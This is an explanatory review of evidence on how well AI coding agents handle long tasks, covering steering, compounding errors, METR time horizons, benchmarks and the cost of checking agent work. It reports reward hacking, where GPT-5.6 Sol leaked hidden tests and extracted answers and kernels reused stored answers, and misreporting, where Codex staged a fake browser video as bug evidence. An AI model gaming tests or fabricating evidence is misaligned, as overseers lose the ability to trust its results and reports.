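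GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 26 kernels right in both conditions. With the descriptions, their average speed rose from 1.69 to 2.49 times that of a common baseline. Opus 4.8, the model behind Arsenal, improved the most, from 1.38 to 2.31, and nearly matched the experts' 2.33. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts even without the descriptions, at 2.68, and improved to 3.33 with them.

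These results contradict the broad claim that agents don't lack information, but they are compatible with the narrower finding that Arsenal gained little from manuals and sample code. Li and colleagues' descriptions told the agent which of many possible designs to use, so they supplied direction as well as information. The descriptions also came from experts' finished kernels, which a team working on a new problem wouldn't have.

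### Redirecting an agent without a person

An automated system may be able to redirect an agent as well as a person can. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NVIDIA that worked on an attention kernel for seven days without human help. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6. It could consult manuals, source code and all earlier versions of the kernel, and it could run a program that tested and timed each attempt. When the agent stopped improving the kernel or kept making edits that failed, an automated supervisor reviewed the history of the run and suggested several new directions.

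The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. Its final kernel was up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN. Across 80 configurations, most of which the agent had not tuned for, the kernel was on average 3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4.

One of its improvements involved registers, the resource behind KernelSeek's supposed floor. FlashAttention-4 divides the registers among groups of threads that do different jobs, and the agent's kernel had followed the same division. The profiler showed that one group was running out and using slower memory, while another had registers to spare. Without a person questioning the register limit, the agent moved some of the spare registers to the first group, which made one type of attention 2.1 percent faster.

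Chen and colleagues also ran the system for 24 hours on two other kernels with one component removed at a time. Without the supervisor, the resulting kernels took 88 and 48 percent longer to run. Without the manuals and source code, they took only 2 and 14 percent longer.

This is better evidence than the comparison between KernelSeek and Arsenal because only one component changed at a time, although each figure appears to come from a single search. It supports the view that redirecting an agent matters more than giving it general reference material, and it shows that a program can do some of the redirecting. Since Oliaro and colleagues modelled Arsenal on systems like AVO, Arsenal's failure may be due more to its own design than to autonomous agents in general. However, AVO's main task was narrower, with one vector size and one number format, while KernelSeek's 26 configurations covered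 several vector sizes.

Oliaro and colleagues also tried automated direction. On a Blackwell kernel, a program that reviewed past attempts and wrote new hypotheses raised the speed from 0.29 to 0.78 times that of FlashAttention-4 in four rounds, then stalled. When a person asked where the time was going, the agent found that the program around the kernel spent about 38 microseconds per call copying data. Removing the copy closed the gap with FlashAttention-4. The researchers infer that automated search can't move to a part of the system that nobody has pointed it towards. However, the saved sessions don't include this exchange, so outsiders can't check what the person said.

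They have since written a list of 101 questions that an agent can ask itself, such as whether it is timing what it thinks it is timing. Of these, 72 come only from public sources and have never been used to steer an agent. They also propose an experiment that compares four conditions with the same model and budget: a harness like Arsenal's, a plain agent, an agent that receives questions from the list when it stalls, and an agent with a human questioner. The experiment would show whether the questions work without an expert to choose them, but nobody has run it yet.

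### Experts and agents in a kernel contest

More evidence comes from a 2026 contest to speed up kernels for FlashInfer, a library used in running language models. The contest had two categories, according to *Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the entries. In the full-agent category, the submitted agent had to produce the kernel from start to finish, while the agent-assisted category allowed people and agents to work together.

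*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the contest's five kernels. The table gives speeds relative to FlashInfer's own kernels, so 1 means equal speed.

| Kernel | Autonomous system | Agents with expert direction | Rounds in the autonomous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 14.54 | 29.68 | 29 |
| Selecting entries for sparse attention | 3.81 | 18.05 | 20 |
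| Gated Delta Net, whole prompt | 1.03 | 13.70 | 10 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.27 | 1.62 | 40 |
| Gated Delta Net, one token at a time | 0.83 | 1.12 | 10 |

The expert-directed agents won on every kernel, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25. The experts collected reference kernels, built the tests and profiling tools, decided which results to accept, and switched models or programming languages when progress stopped. Because they supplied all four kinds of help at once, the study can't show which kinds mattered.

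The autonomous system was also a weak baseline. It had only 10 to 40 rounds per kernel and relied on the evolutionary search program LoongFlow. According to *FastKernels* (2026), another group of researchers found during the contest that search-based methods did far worse than a coding agent working on the kernel directly.

Some autonomous entries were stronger. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report first place in the full-agent category for Gated Delta Net and second place in the assisted category. Agents wrote every line of both entries. Since the contest ranked the two categories separately, these placings don't show how much the human help added.

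*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer account of what people contributed. The team's mixture-of-experts kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with 1.68 for the best result in the assisted category. The team didn't review or edit the code, but they pushed agents to try bolder changes when small ones stopped helping. They also corrected agents that had blamed a useful change for an unrelated bug and undone it, and pointed out published examples that the agents had missed. The agents could have found these examples on the web, but they didn't search hard enough.

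Luo and colleagues also had to define what counted as a real speedup. Some early kernels appeared more than 1,000 times as fast as the reference because they reused stored answers, so the team added a rule against this to every agent's instructions.

Checks designed by people can also miss errors. Shui and colleagues' harness normally tried each test case with three random inputs, and their kernel for selecting entries passed. After the team had submitted it, the contest's own validation found errors in two of the 128 test cases. When the researchers repeated one of these cases 200 times, the kernel gave 3 wrong answers. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

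$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each trial had a 3 in 200 chance (1.5 percent) of revealing the error, three trials would reveal it only about 4 percent of the time, and 100 trials would reveal it 78 percent of the time. Someone had to ask whether three trials were enough, because asking the agent whether its tests had passed would not have exposed the problem.

### How often users correct agents

Kernel contests are unusually difficult and involve people with unusual expertise, but users also correct agents in everyday programming. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but carefully corrects the agent's work. Even in "vibe coding", where people leave the coding to the agent, 36.7 percent of sessions fit this type. Users changed their goals in only 4.6 percent of vibe-coding sessions, so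 changes of mind probably explain few of the corrections.

Despite frequent correction, a model rated 87.5 percent of the sessions at 50 or above for success. The 50 worst sessions scored between 2 and 15. The most common problems in those sessions were that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful, or that the agent did work unrelated to the request.

Some steering is how people specify what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 code-editor sessions, in which developers rarely described the whole task at the start and instead refined their requests along the way. It also cites an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions, in which only 44 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the final saved version. Some of the rest was presumably wrong, but developers also discard working code when they see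 the result and decide they want something else.

Better agents seem to need less correction. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user and found a strong negative correlation between an agent's performance and the amount of correction it needed. The simulated user couldn't interrupt an agent while it was working, and the method works best when the user's goals are clear from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about projects in which people work out what they want as they go.

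Software can also do some of the correcting. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that watches a coding agent and steps in when it departs from the user's instructions. Its developers tested the system in a production environment that serves thousands of programmers. In one example, the coding agent strayed from an explicit instruction, and the second agent told it which tool to call and with what settings. The user had already given the instruction, so the second agent only had to compare it with what the coding agent was doing.

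## Whether newer models remove these limits

AI companies have already replaced most of the models that stalled in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, which built Carlini's compiler. One argument is that better models will remove the limits without anyone having to solve them one by one. On this view, long projects fail because of the same small mistakes that spoil short ones but have more steps where those mistakes can happen, and each new model makes fewer mistakes per step.

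### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting through a task of n steps is

$$P = p^n$$

At 99 percent per step, the agent completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is about 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Making a tenth as many errors therefore lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long. On a short test, the same improvement might raise the score by a point or two, so large projects could become feasible while progress on short tasks looks slow.

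The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent can't repair any of them. Real runs violate all three assumptions. Agents often recover from errors, and their mistakes tend to cluster, as Rahman and colleagues found.

The formula also doesn't account for an agent that makes almost no errors but still fails to make progress. Arsenal, the unsteered kernel agent, stalled even though nearly every version it wrote gave correct results.

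### Whether long tasks fail more than short ones predict

The argument can be tested by measuring an agent on the separate stages of a long task, multiplying the results, and comparing the product with how often it completes the whole task. *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes this comparison and calls the difference the horizon residual:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

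Suppose an agent can make each of four repairs 80 percent of the time when it starts from correct code. From compounding alone, we would expect it to complete all four 41 percent of the time. If it does so only 10 percent of the time, the residual is about 1.4, meaning the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its short-task skill. Something about doing the repairs in one long run must be making the later ones harder.

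The paper runs no experiments and finds no earlier study that made the full comparison, but it cites two that come close. ChainSWE tested agents on 100 chains of bugs from real projects. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when every earlier fix in the code was correct, and 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. SWE-Milestone made a similar comparison using 98 larger changes, called milestones, in seven projects. Scores were around 80 percent or higher when each milestone started from correct code, but the best score was 38 percent when agents continued from their own earlier work. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, one agent's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent.

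Some of this drop could still be ordinary compounding. In the strictest case, an agent can complete a stage only if it has completed every earlier one. The average share of n stages it completes is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k$$

ChainSWE's chains have about three bugs each, and SWE-Milestone's projects average 14 milestones. The rough estimate in the table is based on these lengths.

| | Each stage from correct code | Strictest compounding predicts | Continuous work |
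|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE | 58.9% | 38% | 36.5% |
| SWE-Milestone, one agent on scikit-learn | 93.2% | 61% | 21.1% |

Compounding could explain nearly all of the drop in ChainSWE, but only if every bug depended completely on the ones before it, which seems unlikely. Compounding can't explain the scikit-learn result unless that project has an unusually long chain of milestones. That result is also a single, possibly extreme case, and starting each milestone separately may give an agent more time in total. Still, the two studies suggest that agents working on their own code do worse than their performance on short tasks would predict.

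Comparisons between separate tasks can instead show success falling more slowly with task length than compounding failures would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length doubled the number of chances to fail, the second figure would be 0.46 squared, or 21 percent. The March figures, 23 and 13 percent, show the same pattern.

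A likely reason is that agents don't fail at random. METR ran a GPT-5 agent six times on each task in a set that takes an expert between 90 minutes and three hours per task. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an independent 50 percent chance of success on every run would pass all six on fewer than 2 percent of tasks.

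The same thing happens on much shorter tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude models three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Claude Fable 5 passed 57 of 63 runs, and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 58. Three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on one task, which it failed in every run. When failures are concentrated like this, progress consists largely of new models solving particular problems that earlier ones couldn't, and a steady decline in average errors doesn't show which problems will be solved next.

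### Time horizons

The best-known evidence that models keep improving is METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P is the model's predicted chance of success, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

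Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports an earlier forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with about 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours early in the year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

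The individual estimates are very uncertain. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to its choice of tasks, which often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The collection it used at the time had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its ability ends. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

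The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the trend.

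Equal increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

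Cheating is a more serious problem for the newest models. METR (2026) detected more cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard harness than with any public model it had tested that way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts, so it's hard to tell how much of a longer horizon comes from greater skill at the work rather than at getting around it.

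METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, but they still spent those hours steering the model. This was a pilot study of a single task.

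### Rebuilding whole programs

METR's tasks cover many kinds of work, so a long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can build large software. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests that ability directly. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program any number of times and see some of the tests. The 25 programs include interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test, including those hidden from the agent, which on average make up about a third of the total.

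Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command. This is some of the strongest evidence that an agent can complete a large, coherent program without human steering.

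The benchmark also shows rapid improvement. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56 percent. Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Every model still failed the most complex tasks, even though the agents had enormous budgets and one worked for 19 days on a single attempt.

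The models had probably seen the original programs in training, as with Carlini's compiler. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they seemed to remember. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't appear to explain the results.

MirrorCode also removes several of the difficulties that cause stalls elsewhere. The agent can learn almost everything about what the new program should do from the original, so it never has to ask a user or guess. Its code doesn't have to fit into an existing system, and the score depends on the program's output, not its speed. The results are strong evidence that length alone is becoming less of an obstacle, but they are not much evidence about how models handle incomplete specifications like those in LoLBench.

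### When time runs out

Progress looks much less steady in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues. The benchmark has 46 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific computing and games, and gives partial credit for each part of a task. The paper tested 17 models, none of them from Anthropic. The best, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95 percent of the credit on 28.3 percent of the tasks and full credit on 19.6 percent, while ten models never earned full credit on any task.

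Progress across successive GPT models has been uneven. GPT-5.4 reached the 95 percent mark on 1 of the 46 tasks, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached it on 7. On the shorter tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 percent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

Compounding failures alone could explain the drop from 88.8 percent on short tasks to 15.2 percent (7 of 46) on long ones, without any special weakness on long tasks. An agent that completes 88.8 percent of short tasks would complete 16 in a row about 15 percent of the time, and a task in the longer benchmark could easily contain that much work. The two scores also come from different harnesses.

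The time limit probably also lowered the scores. Agents had 90 minutes and the average run lasted 88.9, so many must have run out of time. MirrorCode's current rules allow seven days. Li and colleagues also adjusted the tasks' difficulty by testing them on DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept 46 of 120 candidates, so low scores partly result from how they built the benchmark.

### Gorman's wall

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts that agents will become reliable enough to work alone. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Gorman argues that people underestimate the step from 90 to 99 percent reliability, which requires removing nine out of ten remaining errors. In Gorman's experience with software that must not fail, this takes as much work as reaching 90 percent did, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much again.

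Gorman separates the chance that the model gets a step right, C, from the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads, P. The reliability of a step is then

$$R = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - P)$$

If the model is right 99 percent of the time and the checks catch 90 percent of its errors, R is 99.9 percent. Better checks can therefore raise R as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Gorman objects that checks this good are expensive, and that even 99.9 percent isn't enough for very long runs. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error. He expects an agent's unsupervised work to have a most economical length, with a person still involved beyond that.

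Taken literally, the claim that each tenfold cut in errors takes equal effort doesn't imply that progress will stop. If AI companies kept up the same effort and cut errors tenfold every year, the length of task that agents could finish would also grow tenfold every year, which is about the rate METR reports. For progress to stop, each tenfold cut would have to take more effort than the one before. Gorman also says that effort rises exponentially near perfect reliability, but he bases this on human software teams and gives no measurements of agents.

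The partial scores in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench are consistent with Gorman's view that the end of a task is the hardest part. Of 782 runs, 90 earned between 75 and 95 percent of the credit. Only 50 earned more, and about half of those earned full credit. However, some of the 90 may have needed only a few more minutes.

Time horizons can't settle the question, because METR reports them only for success rates of 50 and 80 percent. If errors compounded as in the simple formula, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of only about 35 minutes. METR doesn't measure 99 percent horizons, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but there is the least evidence at those levels, where Gorman expects the most trouble.

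### Progress where answers can be checked

Another objection is that models improve fastest at work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which tests provide for coding and known answers provide for mathematics. The choice of a research direction is harder to score because it might take months to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models also had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

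This objection applies to stalls caused by missing requirements, since a test can't reward an agent for meeting a requirement nobody wrote down. It applies less well to performance work, because a program's speed is easy to measure. Yet in OpenAI's report, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Much of that code can be tested and timed, so a lack of automatic checks probably isn't the only reason agents struggle with it.

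*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Using a general index of model ability, Naam estimates that the best models in September had an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizons Naam derives from the companies' internal work are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The index-based estimate is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

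The size of this gap depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold. If more than one in five real requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an impossible demand, no task is short enough for agents to succeed 80 percent of the time. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation. OpenAI's agents nearly doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, so agents are improving at real work too, even if their performance there lags far behind the benchmarks.

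### What each side predicts

If the limits are temporary, METR's time horizon should keep growing at roughly its present rate and reach about 400 hours by November 2027. Agents should also lose less when they build on their own code, and experts should need to correct them less often. OpenAI expects this kind of progress. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

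Gorman's argument implies that agents will keep improving but that companies will stop lengthening their unsupervised runs once the extra checking costs more than it saves. If progress depends on automatic checks, scores on benchmarks like MirrorCode should rise quickly while agents still miss unstated requirements.

Repeating Carlini's compiler project with a current model and the same prompt and tests would help to separate these predictions. A script can measure whether the boot code fits into 32 KB, so even someone who thinks progress follows automatic checks should expect a newer model to manage it eventually. The system headers that the agents hard-coded are a better test, because Carlini's tests didn't reveal that shortcut. A model that handled the headers properly would have met a requirement that nothing in the project enforced.

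## Whether competent output is now cheap

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if each attempt costs little. A company could have an agent write ten versions of a database change, keep the one that works and delete the rest. Some people who work with agents go further and argue that software has become cheap. If they are right, a stalled run is a small expense, and it matters less how soon newer models stop stalling.

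### Who makes the claim

Willison argues in *Writing code is cheap now* that delivering new code costs almost nothing. He advises developers to hand an agent any idea they would normally reject as not worth the time, since the worst result is some wasted tokens. But he doesn't think good code is cheap. It has to solve the right problem, handle errors, come with tests and accurate documentation, and stay easy to change, and someone has to confirm that it works. He writes that agents help with most of this but still leave a substantial burden on the developer.

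Lattner made a similar distinction after reading the code of Claude's C compiler. He thinks agents automate implementation, which makes design and the long-term care of systems more important. He also expects agents to take over much of the work of rewriting existing software or translating it into another language.

Others make stronger claims. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens during early access to GPT-6 Astra and placed the model in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The programmer Dan Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that he is comfortable shipping large amounts of agent-written code that no human has reviewed, as long as it is tested heavily enough.

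In its strongest form, the claim is that anyone who can describe a program can get a version as good as a competent engineer's for a small fraction of the engineer's pay. That is broader than what Willison, Lattner or Luu writes, and it requires four things to be true:

- An attempt costs little.
- A good share of attempts are competent.
- It costs little to tell the competent attempts from the others.
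- It costs little to specify the program beforehand and maintain it afterwards.

### The price of a resolved task

LoLBench, the benchmark of large changes to existing systems, provides prices for some difficult work. Peng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code cost an average of $15.30 per attempt and resolved 14 percent of the tasks. If an attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, the spending per success is

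$$\frac{c}{p} = \frac{15.30}{0.14} \approx 109$$

or about $109. The table applies the same calculation to the three agents that also received a file tree and a list of interfaces from the developers' solution.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Cost per resolved task, proposal only | Cost per resolved task, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | $15.30 | $109 | $45 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.70 | $390 | $43 |
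| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.50 | $50 | $5 |

These figures are rough. Opus 5 succeeded on 14 of 100 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 8.5 to 22 percent, or roughly $70 to $180 per success. DeepSeek's $50 figure is based on a single success. The cost also depends on the harness. With mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5 again resolved 14 tasks, but at $43.60 per attempt, or $311 per success.

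A human developer would cost far more. Willison estimates that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code take most developers a full day or longer. At 300 lines a day, the smallest changes in LoLBench, about 1,000 lines, would take just over three days, and the average change of 5,500 lines would take more than 18. METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in one experiment and $50 in another. At those rates, with eight-hour days, the smallest change would cost between $1,300 and $4,000 and the average one between $7,300 and $22,000.

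The tasks that Opus 5 resolved were probably easier than average, so the smallest change is the fairer comparison, and $109 is at most about 8 percent of its human cost. Agents also cost less on larger projects, since a team of engineers would have charged far more than $20,000 for Carlini's compiler. Attempts are therefore cheap, at least when somebody limits them. One of Luu's acquaintances left an agent working on what he expected to be a small goal. A few days later, the agent's estimate of its token costs was $60 million, and when he asked again, it was $200,000.

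A cheap attempt can also produce nothing of value. Luu had GPT-5.5 try to speed up the same piece of code 50 times. The runs cost an average of $24.21 each and made the code 1% faster. Luu expects that a person would get much better results by working by hand or by telling the agent exactly what to do.

### What the $109 leaves out

Peng and colleagues knew which 14 attempts had succeeded because they had tests for every task. Developers had written many of those tests along with the finished feature. A company that orders a new feature has no such tests yet, so somebody has to examine the attempts. If checking one attempt costs v, the cost per success becomes

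$$\frac{c + v}{p}$$

If an expert spends an hour checking each attempt, the price rises from $109 to $466 at $50 an hour, and to $1,181 at $150 an hour. An hour is not long to check a change of several thousand lines, and the expert's time already costs several times as much as the agent's.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when good attempts are rare. Suppose a reviewer approves every good attempt but also one in ten of the bad ones. If 14 percent of attempts were good, the reviewer would approve about 23 of every 100, and nearly 40 percent of those approved would be bad. If 90 percent were good, as they can be for small repairs, the same reviewer would approve 91, and only one of those would be bad.

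The calculation also assumes that another attempt at a failed task has the same 14 percent chance of success. If that were true, ten attempts per task would resolve 78 percent of the tasks. At the other extreme, Opus 5 might always succeed on the same 14 tasks and never on the other 86. A company that stopped after one success or ten failures on each task would then make 874 attempts and spend about $13,400 to resolve only 14 tasks, or $955 each.

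Peng and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth. Luu looked at DeepSWE, where each model tries every task four times, and found that the best models passed most tasks either every time or almost never. METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 were more mixed, but the agent still failed every time on about a third of the tasks. So $109 buys a resolved task, but the buyer can't choose which one, and a team that needs a particular change from the other 86 may not get it however much it spends.

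The $45 figure has a different gap. For a new feature, an engineer would have to work out the file tree and interface list. Counting only the agent's costs, this guidance saves money if producing it costs less than $22 per task, because

$$\frac{15.20 + 22}{0.34} \approx 109$$

$22 pays for 26 minutes of an engineer's time at $50 an hour, or 9 minutes at $150 an hour. Few engineers could plan a change across dozens of files that quickly. The guidance may still be worth paying for because it raises the number of tasks the agent can do from 14 to 34. But the main expense would then be the engineer's planning, which the agent hasn't made cheap.

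### Passing the tests and satisfying an expert

Existing tests don't remove the need for review either. METR (2026) measured how often project maintainers would accept code that passes them. Four maintainers of three widely used Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from agents.

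The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the five models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

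Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which another round of edits could fix. Others broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Style problems made up a larger share of the newer models' failures. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted patches barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

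The agents in METR's study had one try, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, so the result doesn't mean that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The human patches averaged only 17 changed lines, so the study also provides little evidence about large changes. But METR made the test easier for the agents in a few ways, for instance by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

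Tests can also reject sound work. OpenAI warns that the tests in a pull request, a proposed change to a project, can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. That could make an agent's success rate look too low and its price too high. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 issues had a patch that the tests rejected but the maintainers approved.

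Most attempts still fail when judged by customers' standards. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.5 percent for the best agent at the benchmark's release. The rate is rising quickly, but many of the projects involve architecture, video or graphic design, so it doesn't measure programming alone. The newest models also fell short of an employer's standard when Hong gave them Epoch AI's own work.

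An agent's account of its work can't replace checking the work. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and supplied a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had filmed an artificial browser environment built to show the failure.

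Luu caught this because something about a convincing video felt wrong to him. He now thinks agents help experts more than beginners. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for models, suggested to him that this is because models are good at producing counterfeits and experts can spot them. If so, checking is easiest for people who could have written the software themselves.

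### More code, but how much more software?

If competent output now took little effort, developers with agents should be finishing much more work. METR has tried to measure this by randomly choosing the tasks on which developers may use AI. In its first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). A second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, began that August. Developers returning from the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI and new participants took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown.

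METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. So the people and tasks that benefit most from agents were the most likely to be missing.

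Later evidence from METR avoids some of these problems but has others. Everyone in METR's fixed-task experiment used an agent, so it can't show how they would have done without one. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they thought it raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their speed before.

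The gap between speed and value has a simple explanation in economics. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026) sets out a model for estimating what that does to a researcher's total output. In its simplest version,

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

In the formula U = M^β, M is the factor by which merged code increases, β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI, and U is the factor by which total output increases. If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, eight times as much code doubles the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, limits the gain. The answer stays close to 2 even if extra code can replace other work more easily, or less easily, than the formula implies.

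METR researcher Thomas Kwa uses this model to argue that the true figure for Anthropic is above 2. His argument assumes that a line of merged code is worth as much as it used to be. If the eightfold increase in code brought only a fourfold increase in useful code, the gain in the example would fall from 2 to about 1.6. The eightfold figure also comes from a company that sells coding agents, and it describes people who know those agents unusually well.

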